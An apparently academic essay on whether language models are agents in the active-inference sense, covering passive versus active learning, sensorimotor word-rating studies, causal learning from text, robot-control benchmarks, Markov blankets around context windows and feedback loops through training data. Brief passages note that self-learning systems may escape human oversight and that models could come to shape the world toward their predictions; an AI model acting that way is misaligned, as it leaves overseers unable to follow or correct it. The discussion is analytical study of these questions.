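Two other findings suggest what might happen to a passively trained network that later starts to act. When Held's group let previously passive kittens walk, the kittens learned to stretch out a paw towards an approaching surface, but they needed significantly more hours of practice than kittens that had always walked. This suggests that a passive start can delay learning without doing permanent damage. The wheelchair result, if it holds up, suggests that the benefits of practice are specific to what is practised. By analogy, a model that learns by running commands should come to understand computers better but learn little more about walking or cups.

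### Three routes for AI

*Shared worlds, shared minds* extends the argument from how organisms learn to why they learn. According to the paper, organisms act at several timescales. They move their eyes to see, pursue goals over minutes or years, and reshape their environments as societies. They also sense the state of their own bodies, which teaches them what is good or bad for them. In a model of the world built this way, usefulness to the animal comes before accuracy. The animal represents itself in this model as separate from its surroundings, with a Markov blanket as the boundary.

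Pezzulo and colleagues then describe three routes for future AI, mainly with robots in mind. Developers could keep scaling up passive training, let systems learn by interacting with their surroundings, or have them learn alongside people, as children do. The second route doesn't require a body. Their example is a digital sports coach that advises athletes, measures their performance and learns which advice works.

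On the first route, they concede that agency in learning may be unnecessary with enough varied data, because the data would cover every contingency that matters and the system would arrive at good internal representations anyway. This is a large concession, since *Generating meaning* had called learning through action essential to genuine understanding. The later paper treats that as an open question, at least for useful representations.

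Pezzulo and colleagues still prefer interaction mainly because learning only from human data may impose a ceiling, since the learner can't go beyond what people know and have expressed. This reason is weaker than it looks, because a reader can combine facts from two books and reach a conclusion that neither author knew. The ceiling also doesn't apply in any simple way to language models trained on their own attempts at mathematics and programming, since the best attempts need not resemble anything a person wrote. Pezzulo and colleagues would presumably count such training as a step towards their second route.

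They recommend that route only with reservations, because systems that learn by themselves give people fewer opportunities to oversee them and may develop strategies that nobody can follow. They therefore favour the third route, hypothesising that a system which learns alongside people would come to share human norms from the start. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether this is feasible.

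### Five circuits

*Grounded world models* (July 2026) supports the position with more neuroscience. It defines a world model as a set of hidden states plus a *transition model*, which predicts how those states change on their own and in response to the agent's actions. It then describes five kinds of neural circuit that support such models in animals, and these match the checklist for agency quite well.

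| Circuit | What it does | Nearest condition on the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Tracks where the animal is and where possible routes would take it | Predictions conditional on action; planning depth |
| Affordances | Identifies what the animal could do with the things around it | Predictions conditional on action |
| Exploration | Estimates how much there is to learn and adjusts curiosity to match | Information seeking |
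| Bodily regulation | Infers the body's needs and prepares to meet them | Preferences; stakes |
| Self and other | Cancels out the expected effects of the animal's own movements | Telling its own acts from events |

The navigation circuit is the best understood. Place cells in a rat's hippocampus fire when the rat is in a particular spot. Grid cells in a neighbouring region fire at many spots, arranged in a hexagonal pattern, and the rat's brain uses them to keep track of its position as it moves. Bursts of activity also represent places ahead of the rat, along routes it might take.

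The same circuit seems to handle more abstract matters. In one experiment, rats held down a lever while a tone changed pitch and released it when the tone reached a target pitch. Some of the cells that had fired at particular places now fired at particular pitches. In another experiment, people learned how competent and popular some fictional characters were. While they used this knowledge to make inferences, brain scans picked up a six-fold pattern of the sort grid cells would produce. Pezzulo and colleagues take such findings to suggest that abstract thought reuses machinery for moving around. The findings fit that view, but they can't rule out abstract thought in a system without such machinery.

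An affordance is a possibility for action that depends on both the animal and its surroundings. As a lion approaches a gazelle, the lion becomes able to reach it, and the gazelle's ways of escape disappear. Animals can also act to create affordances, as when a boxer steps close enough to land a jab. In the primate brain, one stream of visual processing specifies the available actions, and another supplies information for choosing among them.

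The exploration circuit involves noradrenaline, a chemical that raises alertness and speeds up learning when there is something to find out. Pezzulo and colleagues describe it as tracking expected information gain, the same quantity that leads the lizard to stay put to learn where it is. Bodily regulation anticipates needs as well as correcting them, and ranges from automatic sweating to buying an umbrella. In the fifth circuit, the brain sends its sensory areas a copy of each motor command, or a prediction of what the animal should feel as a result. Those areas can then dampen their response to the expected sensations and respond mainly to those caused by the outside world.

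One finding complicates the claim that animals owe their models to their own actions. Grid cell activity can appear before an animal has any experience of navigating, and Pezzulo and colleagues say that much of the circuit's organisation is already in place by then. The animal's movements then calibrate the map and align it with the world. So the map's form comes from evolution, through the successes and failures of the animal's ancestors.

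A defender of language models could say that they also inherit, through text, what others learned by acting, but this inheritance differs from an animal's. An animal inherits a nervous system that natural selection preserved because it was good at controlling the kind of body the animal has. Text contains what people thought worth writing down for other people, who already had bodies and could fill in what was left out.

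The roundworm *C. elegans*, which has fewer than 400 neurons, separates agency from understanding even more clearly. When researchers held a worm still and recorded from 109 of its neurons, the activity kept cycling through patterns that correspond to crawling forwards, reversing and turning. Pezzulo and colleagues call this a minimal grounded model, which mainly represents the worm's own movements rather than the outside world. The worm finds its own food, although any language model encodes far more facts about the world.

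### Language first, action second

*Grounded world models* mainly objects to the order in which systems learn. Many robots now run on vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions into movements. Developers often build these models on top of a pretrained language model, so text provides the framework, and sight and movement come later. Children learn in the opposite order. A child handles and breaks things before learning the word "fragile", so the word attaches to something the child already knows.

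Pezzulo and colleagues think this matters when somebody asks a robot to pass a cup and be careful because it's fragile. The robot has to know where the cup is, how to grip it, what will happen if it slips, and why the owner would mind. They suspect that the language-first approach is popular partly because it suits computing hardware. Text is compact, plentiful and easy to process, whereas experience of moving around is continuous and hard to collect.

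The developmental story is convincing for children, but it's less clear that the order makes a lasting difference to machines. The previously passive kittens also started in the wrong order, and they caught up on the one skill that Held's group measured after extra practice. A robot that begins with language might likewise need more physical experience before the word "fragile" affects its grip, or it might need less, because it already knows which objects people call fragile. Researchers could test this by giving the same amount of physical practice to robots with and without prior language training.

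Pezzulo and colleagues acknowledge that it's unclear whether passive training will run into fundamental limits, and that engineers may be able to do without many biological details once they know the principles. Nobody yet knows which features of animal learning are essential and which are accidents of evolution. They also think it possible that active and passive learners form similar representations of some things, such as space. If so, a network trained only on text about places should contain something like a map.

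## What models learn about sensing and acting from text

Researchers have found something like maps inside language models. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) mentions studies that recovered coordinates in space and time, and the state of a board game, from networks' internal activity. These maps only show where things are, but the argument from passivity is mainly about movement, such as what someone feels on picking up a cup and what changes when they pull a lever.

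### Rating words

Psychologists have asked thousands of volunteers to rate words, for example by how much they experience a flower through smell or with their hands. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, collected ratings of about 4,400 of the same words from four language models. Of the 18 features rated, eleven were sensorimotor, covering six senses and movements of five parts of the body. The other seven included how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine a word was. Prompts asking to what extent "you" experience something kept producing replies that the model had no body, so the researchers asked about human beings instead.

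People also disagree about such things, so Xu and colleagues compared how well each model agreed with individual people to how well those people agreed with one another. The table counts the features on which they found no credible evidence that the model did worse.

| Features | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven without a specific sense or movement, such as pleasantness | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
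| Six senses, including sensations inside the body | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Movements of five body parts | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the especially poor results on movement. People may rarely describe their movements, in which case more detailed writing could fill the gap. Or people may need to have moved to know about movement, even though they can know about colour without having seen it. That would limit what any text can teach about movement. We can't tell from the ratings which explanation is right.

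GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned only from text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also learned from images. In an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) found that average human ratings for vision had a correlation of 0.27 with GPT-3.5's ratings and 0.76 with GPT-4's. The correlations were 0.26 and 0.91 for how easy a word is to imagine, and 0.38 and 0.58 for movements of the legs and feet. In the published version, GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on features closely tied to vision in human ratings. This relationship accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains, but only 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM.

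Images are a plausible cause, but nobody trained two otherwise identical models with and without them, and some of the evidence doesn't fit. Gemini was trained on images but matched people on none of the senses. DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, did about as well as GPT-4. GPT-4o-mini accepts images, yet its vision ratings correlated at −0.08 with people's in Wu, Conde and colleagues' *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (2026).

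Wu and colleagues then trained GPT-4o-mini further on human ratings and tested it on a separate set of words. They measured how closely the similarity between words in the model's ratings correlated with their similarity in people's ratings. Training raised this correlation from 0.192 to 0.724. A version trained only on Dutch speakers' ratings for the senses also improved on English words for movement, from 0.105 to 0.345.

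A network can't gain a sense of touch from a few thousand ratings. It may have learned from them how people use the rating scale, in which case it already had some of the knowledge. Another possibility is that ratings for the senses and for movement are correlated, since people tend to handle the things they touch. When Wu and colleagues presented the ratings as questions and answers, the training helped much less, so these tests partly measure familiarity with the format.

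Chlapanis and colleagues found an even larger effect of format in 21 mostly newer models. They asked each model to list four properties for each of 293 abstract nouns, and classified the answers as sensorimotor, emotional, social or merely verbal associations. For "art", a person might list a painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The models gave more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did, and the best model's pattern of answers correlated with people's at only 0.37, whereas two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. When the models instead rated nouns directly on 14 dimensions such as touch, sound and movement, the best reached 0.76, against about 0.89 for people. Larger models were better at rating but not reliably better at listing properties.

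A model may be able to report something about the senses when asked but make little use of it otherwise. Unprompted use matters more for an agent. A cook, for example, has to remember that the pan is hot without being asked.

In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the study by Xu and colleagues, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) also ask how much sensory experience language already contains. If it contains a lot, a model trained only on text has still received plenty of sensory information second-hand.

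None of these studies tests knowledge of O'Regan and Noë's laws relating movement to sensation. Someone who has never ridden a horse can rate "gallop" sensibly. A model's scores, whether high or low, therefore don't show whether it can predict the effects of a movement.

### Learning to experiment from a record

Knowledge of intervention is easier to test, because an experiment has a right answer. In Clark's example, seeing his furniture makes him more likely to see the cat, but carrying the furniture into the garden won't make the cat appear there. Causality researchers write the first probability as P(cat | furniture) and the second as P(cat | do(furniture)), where "do" means that someone set the variable through their own action.

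Judea Pearl has argued that a system trained only on observed data can learn only observational probabilities, whatever its training objective. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, reply that passive data need not be purely observational. The results in a scientific paper come from interventions, and they are still experimental results when read by someone who didn't run the experiment. Text contains many such records, including descriptions of people debugging programs.

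The argument begins with recordings of an expert facing one unfamiliar system after another. The expert first sets each variable in turn and watches what changes, then uses the results to reach a goal. A learner can copy the first phase as a fixed routine. Carrying out this routine on a new system gives the learner the information it needs for the second phase, so it doesn't need to know in advance how the system works, but it must be able to act after training.

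Lampinen and colleagues trained a small network to imitate an expert on systems of five variables, A to E, with different connections each time. In the training data, D never influenced E, even indirectly, but in the hardest test, adjusting D was the best way to raise E. Although the network had never acted before, it ran experiments, found the connection and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices were closer to the expert's than those of simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value so far. In follow-up tests, only watching the variables was not enough.

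The network could also adapt its experiments. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked five as relevant, and the network learned to test only those five, even in combinations it had never seen.

Lampinen and colleagues then tried Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights that DeepMind had trained only to predict text. They described a game in which objects differ in colour, shape and texture. The player is rewarded for picking the object that is unique in one of these features, but isn't told which feature counts. Before the final choice, the player can change an object's features and pick it to see whether that earns a reward. The prompt contained four worked examples in which the feature that counted was always one of the same two, such as colour or shape. Chinchilla could then solve games in which the third feature counted, but only if the examples included explanations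 or step-by-step reasoning.

This demonstration is modest because the researchers selected examples that worked well and had Chinchilla choose from a list of options. But Chinchilla had no training on reward, so this is an unusually clean test of what a model can learn from predicting text.

These results undermine the inference that a passively trained model has only passive knowledge. Passive learning may still be less effective than acting, and Lampinen and colleagues expect models with some active training to develop more robust strategies. The learner also depended on an expert who intervened. In Bermejo and colleagues' terms, the results count against the claim that a learner must itself act to learn how to experiment. Acting probably makes that learning easier, though the results don't settle this.

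### Predicting the result of an action

In a text environment, such as a computer terminal, an active inference agent's forecast would be a prediction of the text that follows an action:

p(oₜ₊₁ | o₁, a₁, …, oₜ, aₜ)

Here the o's are the observations so far, the a's are the actions, and the last action is the one being considered. For example, given a command to list the files in a folder, a good predictor would leave out a file that an earlier command had deleted. This is a text version of Pezzulo and colleagues' transition model.

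Some developers now train language models specifically to predict what an environment will return. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes one that does this in seven domains, including web searches, terminals, Android phones and desktop computers.

It is less clear how much of this ability comes from ordinary pretraining. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) suggests that predicting varied text may produce implicit models of actions and their effects, but warns that a plausible continuation isn't necessarily accurate. Sometimes the text doesn't contain the answer. *From Word to World* (2025), which treats language models as predictors of text environments, gives the example of a household game that never mentions what is inside a closed drawer, so a model or a person could only guess at the contents.

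Practice seems to improve these predictions. According to *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), language models often struggle to anticipate the consequences of actions. The paper's training method has a model predict the result of an action and rewards it for how closely the prediction matches the real outcome. This produced significant gains on a household text game and a second benchmark, without expert demonstrations or any reward for completing tasks. The result supports Pezzulo and colleagues' view that acting is a good way to learn. But the method starts with a language model that already predicts well enough to learn from this feedback.

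Some theory also addresses when text prediction would yield causal knowledge. An ordinary predictor uses any helpful clue, such as wet umbrellas to predict rain, while a causal predictor uses only the direct causes of what it predicts. *CausalNTP* (2026) proposes a training objective that in theory turns an ordinary predictor into a causal one, if training finds the simplest network that meets the objective. In its analysis, causal prediction depended most on training data that included counterfactuals, which describe how things would have gone if something had been different. People often write counterfactuals, for example in accident reports and letters of regret, so ordinary text supplies at least some of what is needed.

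### Robots

Language models have helped control robots since 2022, when Google's SayCan system used one to break tasks into steps such as fetching a rag, while other software moved the robot. A year later, Google researchers built RT-2, a model that produced the movements itself (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). They had trained it on 130,000 robot demonstrations, so its skill is weak evidence of what a model can learn without them.

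*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested chat models with no robotics training. When the models controlled a robot arm directly in kitchen tasks, they succeeded in at most 5.5% of attempts. None got a humanoid robot to stand up from the floor. They did better when they could write a control program or supervise an already trained controller.

Berman and colleagues also invented a pinball game that no model could have read about. In this game and in balancing a pendulum, older and newer Claude models did about equally well on their first attempts, except for one newer model that started strongly on the pendulum. The newer models did better than the older ones on later attempts, once they had seen the results of earlier ones. They had therefore improved mostly at learning from results, and much less in their initial grasp of how things move.

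Two months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which could specify the exact positions a robot's gripper should move to. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports tests on 12 benchmarks and eight real robot set-ups, with the model's weights fixed throughout. On four tasks with a simulated humanoid, Astra succeeded 70.8% of the time without demonstrations, and 90.8% when it could first study recorded demonstrations and write itself notes and code. On another benchmark, allowing ten times as many steps roughly tripled its success rate, because it could detect a failed action and try again. With real robots it also moved the camera to see what it needed for its next action, which is a clear case of information seeking.

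Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a November 2026 test in which models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice episodes per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then faced ten new scenes per task, with different rooms, lighting and details. Across the ten tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

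GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model could walk the robot to a goal. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

These models can sometimes perform such tasks. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位, in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), reports a test with two real robot arms in which GPT-6.2 Astra tied a knot and unfolded a T-shirt, two tasks no model had managed before. Its average success rate over 16 tasks was 41.2%, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier.

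### Why robots can't isolate the effect of text

These results show that a system can control a body without having developed in one, but not how much of the skill came from text. Today's leading models also learn from images, and their developers train them with reinforcement learning, which gives them practice at acting and seeing the results. Developers don't publish full lists of their training data. In the humanoid test, the models also had a camera to guide them and notes from their practice episodes.

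*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports a small test in which GPT-6 Astra succeeded at picking out objects 90% of the time when it steered a robot from camera images. It succeeded only 25% of the time on an easier version of the task, in which it chose among preset movements from text descriptions. This suggests that camera input matters a great deal, but we can't attribute the whole difference to vision because the set-ups also differed in how the model could move.

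A proper experiment would train several networks of the same size, one on text alone, one on text and images, and others with training on reward added. All of them would then control the same robot using the same written sensor readings. If the text-only network could anticipate the effects of its movements, and not merely correct them afterwards, that would be strong evidence that text teaches something about movement. This would be very expensive at the scale of current models, but smaller networks might be enough to show a difference.

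### Knowledge of action without agency

The short argument against agency depends on the premise that text-trained models make no predictions that depend on their own actions. Chinchilla's success makes this premise hard to defend in general, because choosing a useful experiment requires some grasp of what different actions would reveal. The premise is even harder to defend for current models, which also use images and are trained on reward. A critic can reply that a model may predict what happens when *somebody* pulls a lever without recognising that it has just pulled one itself. This claim is narrower than the original and concerns how a model keeps track of its own behaviour, rather than what it learned from text.

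An active inference agent also needs preferences to compare its forecasts with. A model like the one in *Qwen-AgentWorld* supplies only the forecasts. It can predict what a terminal will display after a command to delete every file, but it simulates the terminal and never issues a command. In Chinchilla's game, the prompt supplied the goal.

A system can also act without using such forecasts. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of work on predicting text environments, describes many language model agents as largely reactive because they choose actions directly from observations, without an explicit model of how their surroundings will change. Under Friston and colleagues' classification, these agents would belong in the same group as the thermostat, even if the underlying network has learned a lot about the world.

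Even a capable system may not use what it has learned when it acts. In one set of household tests, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* found that Astra could focus on its current step and lose track of other changes it had made, such as leaving a refrigerator open, though it could presumably have explained why the door should be closed.

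## Where sensing and acting would occur in a running model

A running language model receives all its input as tokens, including a user's words, the output of a command and, in many current models, encoded images. Its actions also begin as tokens, so the context window is the natural place to look for a Markov blanket, if the model has one.

### Testing the context window

The following derivation is the author's own. It treats the context as the Markov blanket and the network's activations as the internal states. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it turns its input into a prediction. Everything else, including the user and the weather, is external.

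Once training is over and the weights are fixed, the activations depend only on the tokens in the context:

h = f(c)

Here c is the context, h the activations, and f the calculation that the weights define. An observer who knows the context can work out the activations exactly, so learning something about the outside world, ψ, can't improve the observer's knowledge of them. It follows that

p(h, ψ | c) = p(h | c) · p(ψ | c)

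which is the condition for a Markov blanket. Random sampling doesn't spoil this, because the network finishes its calculation before the software picks a token, and that token then joins the context.

Besides the text, the software running a model stores some intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them at every step. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (Pakniyat, 2026) proves that these results add no information beyond the text. Each position in the network can draw only on tokens at or before it, so later tokens never change the results for earlier ones, and processing the text again would produce the same numbers.

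The running model passes the boundary test exactly, although critics doubt that many living things do. But it passes for a trivial reason, since any device that calculates a fixed function of its input will pass in the same way, whether or not its inner workings represent anything outside it. For example, the state of a pocket calculator's circuits depends only on the keys its owner has pressed, so a record of the key presses is a perfect Markov blanket between the circuits and the owner's finances.

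### The blanket is a history

The test works only if the observer has the whole context. Suppose it rains half the time, and a user starts a chat by reporting the weather, correctly nine times out of ten. The latest token is a full stop whether the user reported rain or not. For an observer who knows only that token, activations that encode "rain" raise the probability of rain from 50% to 90%, so inside and outside are still dependent. An observer with the whole text has already seen the report and learns nothing more about the weather from the activations.

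In *Embracing sensorimotor history*, Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022) argue that there is rarely reason to expect a system's inside and outside to be independent given only its current sensory and active states. Under mild assumptions, however, they are independent given the history of those states. A language model's context window holds such a history, at least until the text exceeds its length.

Some active inference researchers think this use of history explains why transformers, the type of network behind most language models, work so well. Parr, Pezzulo and Friston (2025) argue in *Beyond Markov* that transformers implicitly use a non-Markovian generative model, in which predicting the next observation requires memory as well as the current observation. A mechanism called attention picks out the most relevant earlier tokens, whether or not they are recent.

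Pakniyat, on the other hand, describes text generation with a limited window as a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its present one. The two descriptions are compatible because predicting the next *token* takes more than the latest token, while the present *window* is enough to give the probabilities for the next window. Sajid and Medrano (2025), in *Dissociating model architectures from inference computations*, note that a process often looks non-Markovian because an observer sees only part of a larger Markovian system.

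*Beyond Markov* contrasts transformers with deep temporal models, which handle long sequences through a hierarchy of slower and faster levels. Sajid and Medrano found that this contrast, which might count against transformers on the checklist's question about planning depth, is less sharp in practice. They measured how the surprise of each word in *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes* changed as a small transformer received up to 250 tokens of earlier text. When they repeatedly doubled the amount of text instead of adding one token at a time, the changes followed the stepwise pattern of a hierarchical model, with no alteration to the network. The result shows that how a network handles time can't be inferred from its architecture alone, but it doesn't show that transformers plan, because the test only involved predicting a book's text.

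### Counting the weights as internal

The derivation so far treated the weights as a fixed rule. But the weights contain most of what a model learned in training, so there is a good case for including them in its internal states. If they are included, the independence no longer holds.

Suppose an observer doesn't know whether a certain bridge is open and thinks both possibilities equally likely. The training text reported the bridge's status correctly nine times out of ten, and the weights preserve the report. A user now asks, "Is the bridge open?" The question gives no clue, so the observer still assigns a probability of 0.5 to an open bridge and 0.5 to weights that encode "open". Independence would make the probability of both together 0.25. In fact it is 0.45, because training has tied the weights to the bridge. In symbols, writing θ for the weights,

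p(θ, ψ | c) ≠ p(θ | c) · p(ψ | c)

One can restore independence by extending the history backwards to include everything that shaped the weights.

| Internal states | What the observer knows | Independent of the world? |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, with the weights as a fixed rule | The whole context | Yes, trivially |
| Activations, with the weights as a fixed rule | The latest token | No |
| Activations and weights | The whole context | No |
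| Activations and weights | The context and everything that shaped training | Yes |

*Memory and Markov Blankets* (Parr, Da Costa and colleagues, 2021) discusses a similar puzzle about animals. A person who closes their eyes still remembers what they saw, so something in the brain depends on the outside world in a way that present sensations don't explain. Parr and colleagues answer that the blanket describes a steady state, which a system reaches only once its starting conditions no longer affect it. Until then, a shared past can link the inside to the outside. In their simulation, such a dependence appeared across the boundary and then faded.

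A deployed model's weights are frozen, so it keeps what it learned in training. Its knowledge of whether the bridge is open becomes less informative only because somebody may open or close the bridge, while its knowledge of the boiling point of water stays accurate indefinitely. Waiting for a steady state would therefore not give such a model a Markov blanket, except in the limited sense that the changeable parts of the world come to differ from what it learned.

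A model's weights must carry information about the world for the model to be useful, so the failure of independence here isn't a defect. The model passes the boundary test only when we leave out what it has learned, which is a good reason not to use the test to judge agency.

### Does a character have its own boundary?

In a chat, one could treat the assistant's turns as the character's active states and everyone else's turns as its sensory states. *Do LLM's learn to break their sensors?* similarly compares the separation of actions from observations in a prompt to the active and passive parts of a boundary.

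However, turn labels don't reliably show who wrote the text. In the coin-flip experiment described earlier, Claude wrote the end of a message in the user's turn, and a developer can write the opening words of an assistant's reply. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) states the usual requirement for processes that unfold over time, which is that the inside must not directly influence the sensory process and the outside must not directly influence the active one. To meet this requirement, we would have to sort tokens by who wrote them rather than by the turn they appear in.

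The character's internal states would be the part of the activations that encodes its beliefs and aims. With the weights fixed, these states depend only on the context, so the character passes the test as easily as the network does. But any other part of the activations also passes, such as the part that encodes a chair in the same scene, so the test gives no reason to draw a boundary around the character in particular.

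The difficulty is clearer in fiction. Suppose a model writes a scene in which a smuggler hides a package from a customs officer, and the text includes the smuggler's thoughts. The officer doesn't know about the package, but the network that writes the officer's lines has also processed the smuggler's thoughts, and nothing in its design prevents them from affecting what the officer says. A good model may keep those thoughts out of the officer's lines, as a good novelist does, but the separation then depends on how well the model writes.

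Software could give each character a separate context window, so that during the conversation information could pass between them only in the messages they exchanged. This would be a boundary between two running processes, but characters produced by the same weights would still share knowledge and habits they had never communicated. A single assistant in a single chat has no boundary beyond the one its context window provides.

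### Outputs as actions

A boundary shows where a system could sense and act, but not whether it does. Kulveit and colleagues argue that language models do act, and that their supposed passivity is mostly a matter of degree. They treat a model's outputs as the "action states" in its Markov blanket, and the pieces of internet text that end up in its training data as its sensory states. This places the boundary around the weights and whatever changes them, rather than around one conversation.

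A language model's outputs affect the world of text when people publish them on web pages, carry out plans a chatbot suggested, or pick up ideas from its explanations, and when other software takes them as input. Some of the results could in principle appear in a later model's training data.

Kulveit and colleagues found in 2023 that language models lacked fast feedback. A person who moves a hand immediately sees it in a new position. Developers trained new generations of models only about once a year, and what one model had done mostly didn't feed into the training of the next. The paper describes three ways this might change. Published outputs could enter the next model's training data, developers could train later versions on users' conversations, or a model could update continuously as people used it. The feedback loop gets tighter as it gets faster, as more of the old weights carry over,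 and as interactions make up more of the training data.

They add that successive models must be similar enough to "self-identify" with one another. Otherwise the feedback loop does not belong to a single agent, because one model acts and a different one learns from the result, as when a son learns to drive carefully from his father's accident.

According to Kulveit and colleagues, active inference predicts that closing the loop would make models more agent-like. They would learn to change the world so that it matched their predictions more closely. But an earlier essay based mainly on Kulveit's ideas, *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, warns that this need not mean GPT "wants" anything, because the world can come to match a model's predictions without the model intending it. In the essay's example, a computation inside GPT produces a very good explanation of a formula.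 People learn the explanation from ChatGPT and repeat it in papers and blogs. If the same computation arises in the next training run, it predicts the text better than before, so training strengthens it.

### Has the loop already closed?

In a comment on the essay, Alec Tschantz replied that the loop is in a sense already closed. He argued that a language model observes and acts on its context window, and that its environment is whatever else writes there, such as a person. Daniel Filan, the host of the podcast episode *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, raised much the same objection, asking why it isn't enough that a model produces a token and then receives it as input.

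Kulveit agreed that this more or less closes the loop while the model is running, but pointed out that it doesn't normally change how the model learns. He compared it to a short-term memory whose contents are never stored long term. He also guessed that a system trained only on perception would have trouble acquiring deep models of cause and effect later. Experiments by Lampinen and colleagues count against a strong version of this guess, since their networks learned from recordings how to experiment on unfamiliar systems.

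The disagreement arises partly because language models separate training from use, whereas active inference, as *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* notes, usually assumes that predicting, acting and learning run continuously. Tschantz looks for feedback into the model's next input, and Kulveit looks for feedback into its weights. Feedback into the next input seems more important for agency, since a person who can no longer form lasting memories can still reach for a cup, see that they have missed, and try again.

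Tschantz cautions that actions in active inference usually influence the environment, which then produces the desired observation, whereas a language model writes directly into the space it observes, as if a cold lizard could make its skin register warmth without moving into the sun. He notes exceptions, such as when a model asks a question that leads the user to supply the desired observation.

At least three loops are therefore involved, and they differ greatly in speed.

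| Loop | Time for one round | What the output changes | What comes back | What lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token by token | A fraction of a second | The text in the context | The token the model just produced | The text, until the conversation ends |
| Tool result by tool result | Often seconds or minutes | Files, websites, machines | A result that depends on the world | The result in the context, and any changes outside |
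| Deployment to next training run | Months or longer | Published text and people's habits | Training data for a later model | New weights |

Pakniyat treats tokens and tool calls as running on separate clocks in one system. Tokens arrive at a nearly regular rate, while tool calls occur at times nobody can determine in advance.

### Token by token

Tschantz illustrates the fastest loop with a model that writes about the history of human tools while an outside process occasionally inserts random, improbable tokens. He expects the model to observe the disturbance and steer the text back towards something more probable. If the insertions follow a pattern, such as all being related to bronze, the model should accommodate them by writing about tools in the Bronze Age.

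*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) describes similar tests on mathematical reasoning. A model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. A different model then introduced a mistake, for instance by changing "60% of $5" to "60% more than $5", and the original model continued from the altered text. The paper reports that models can recover from such changes without being told about them.

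They don't always do so. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) altered one step in a chain of reasoning and found three kinds of continuation. The model corrected the mistake, reached the right answer without mentioning the mistake, or carried the mistake through to a wrong answer. Continuations of the last kind reused more of the inserted material, which suggests that the altered step influenced them and that their errors weren't just chance.

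A model's own mistakes can also make later mistakes more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each. At every turn, the model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. When answering without reasoning first, even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen proportion of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100.

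Using a larger model didn't remove this effect, but models that reason at length before answering were unaffected by earlier mistakes. The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that a written counter stayed accurate in a task where the model only had to add one at each turn.

These results fit Tschantz's description, but they also fit a simpler one. Whether a model corrects an error or repeats it, it may just be continuing the text in the most likely way. A text with many mistakes will probably contain more, so a good predictor should predict more. After a single odd token in an otherwise careful text, it should predict that the text will become careful again. Showing that a model acts to bring the text into line with a prediction would require evidence that it compares possible continuations by what they would lead to.

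Recovery can also occur without any action. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small networks only on uncorrupted number sequences, such as 2, 4, 6, 8, and then corrupted some of the numbers in new sequences. The networks often still predicted the right next number. One was right about half the time when 40% of the positions were corrupted. Each test was a single prediction from corrupted input, so the experiment did not test whether a model can get a conversation back on course.

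If a system writes its own observations, it can also avoid surprise too easily, by writing something predictable. Pakniyat shows that when a language model always picks the most probable token, its text must eventually enter a repeating cycle, because there are finitely many possible context windows and each leads to exactly one next window. A model endlessly repeating one phrase would be in something like a dark room. But the proof applies to any deterministic machine with a finite number of states, so it isn't evidence of a preference for predictability. The proof also allows the cycle to take an extremely long time to begin, even with GPT-2's window of only 1,024 tokens.

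### Tool result by tool result

The blanket derivation shows an important difference between this loop and the token loop. With the weights fixed, the probabilities for the model's next token, w, depend only on the context, and the software picks one at random. The token is therefore independent of the outside world given the context:

I(w; ψ | c) = 0

where I is mutual information. A model can't learn anything new about the world just by reading what it has written. Writing can still be very useful, because it helps the model work out consequences of what it has, as when a person does a long multiplication on paper. But to find out whether a file exists, the model has to run a command or ask someone.

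So only the tool loop, or a conversation with a person, can supply the information gain that active inference agents seek about their surroundings. The loop also largely avoids Tschantz's caveat because, although the model writes the command, the contents of the disk determine what the command returns.

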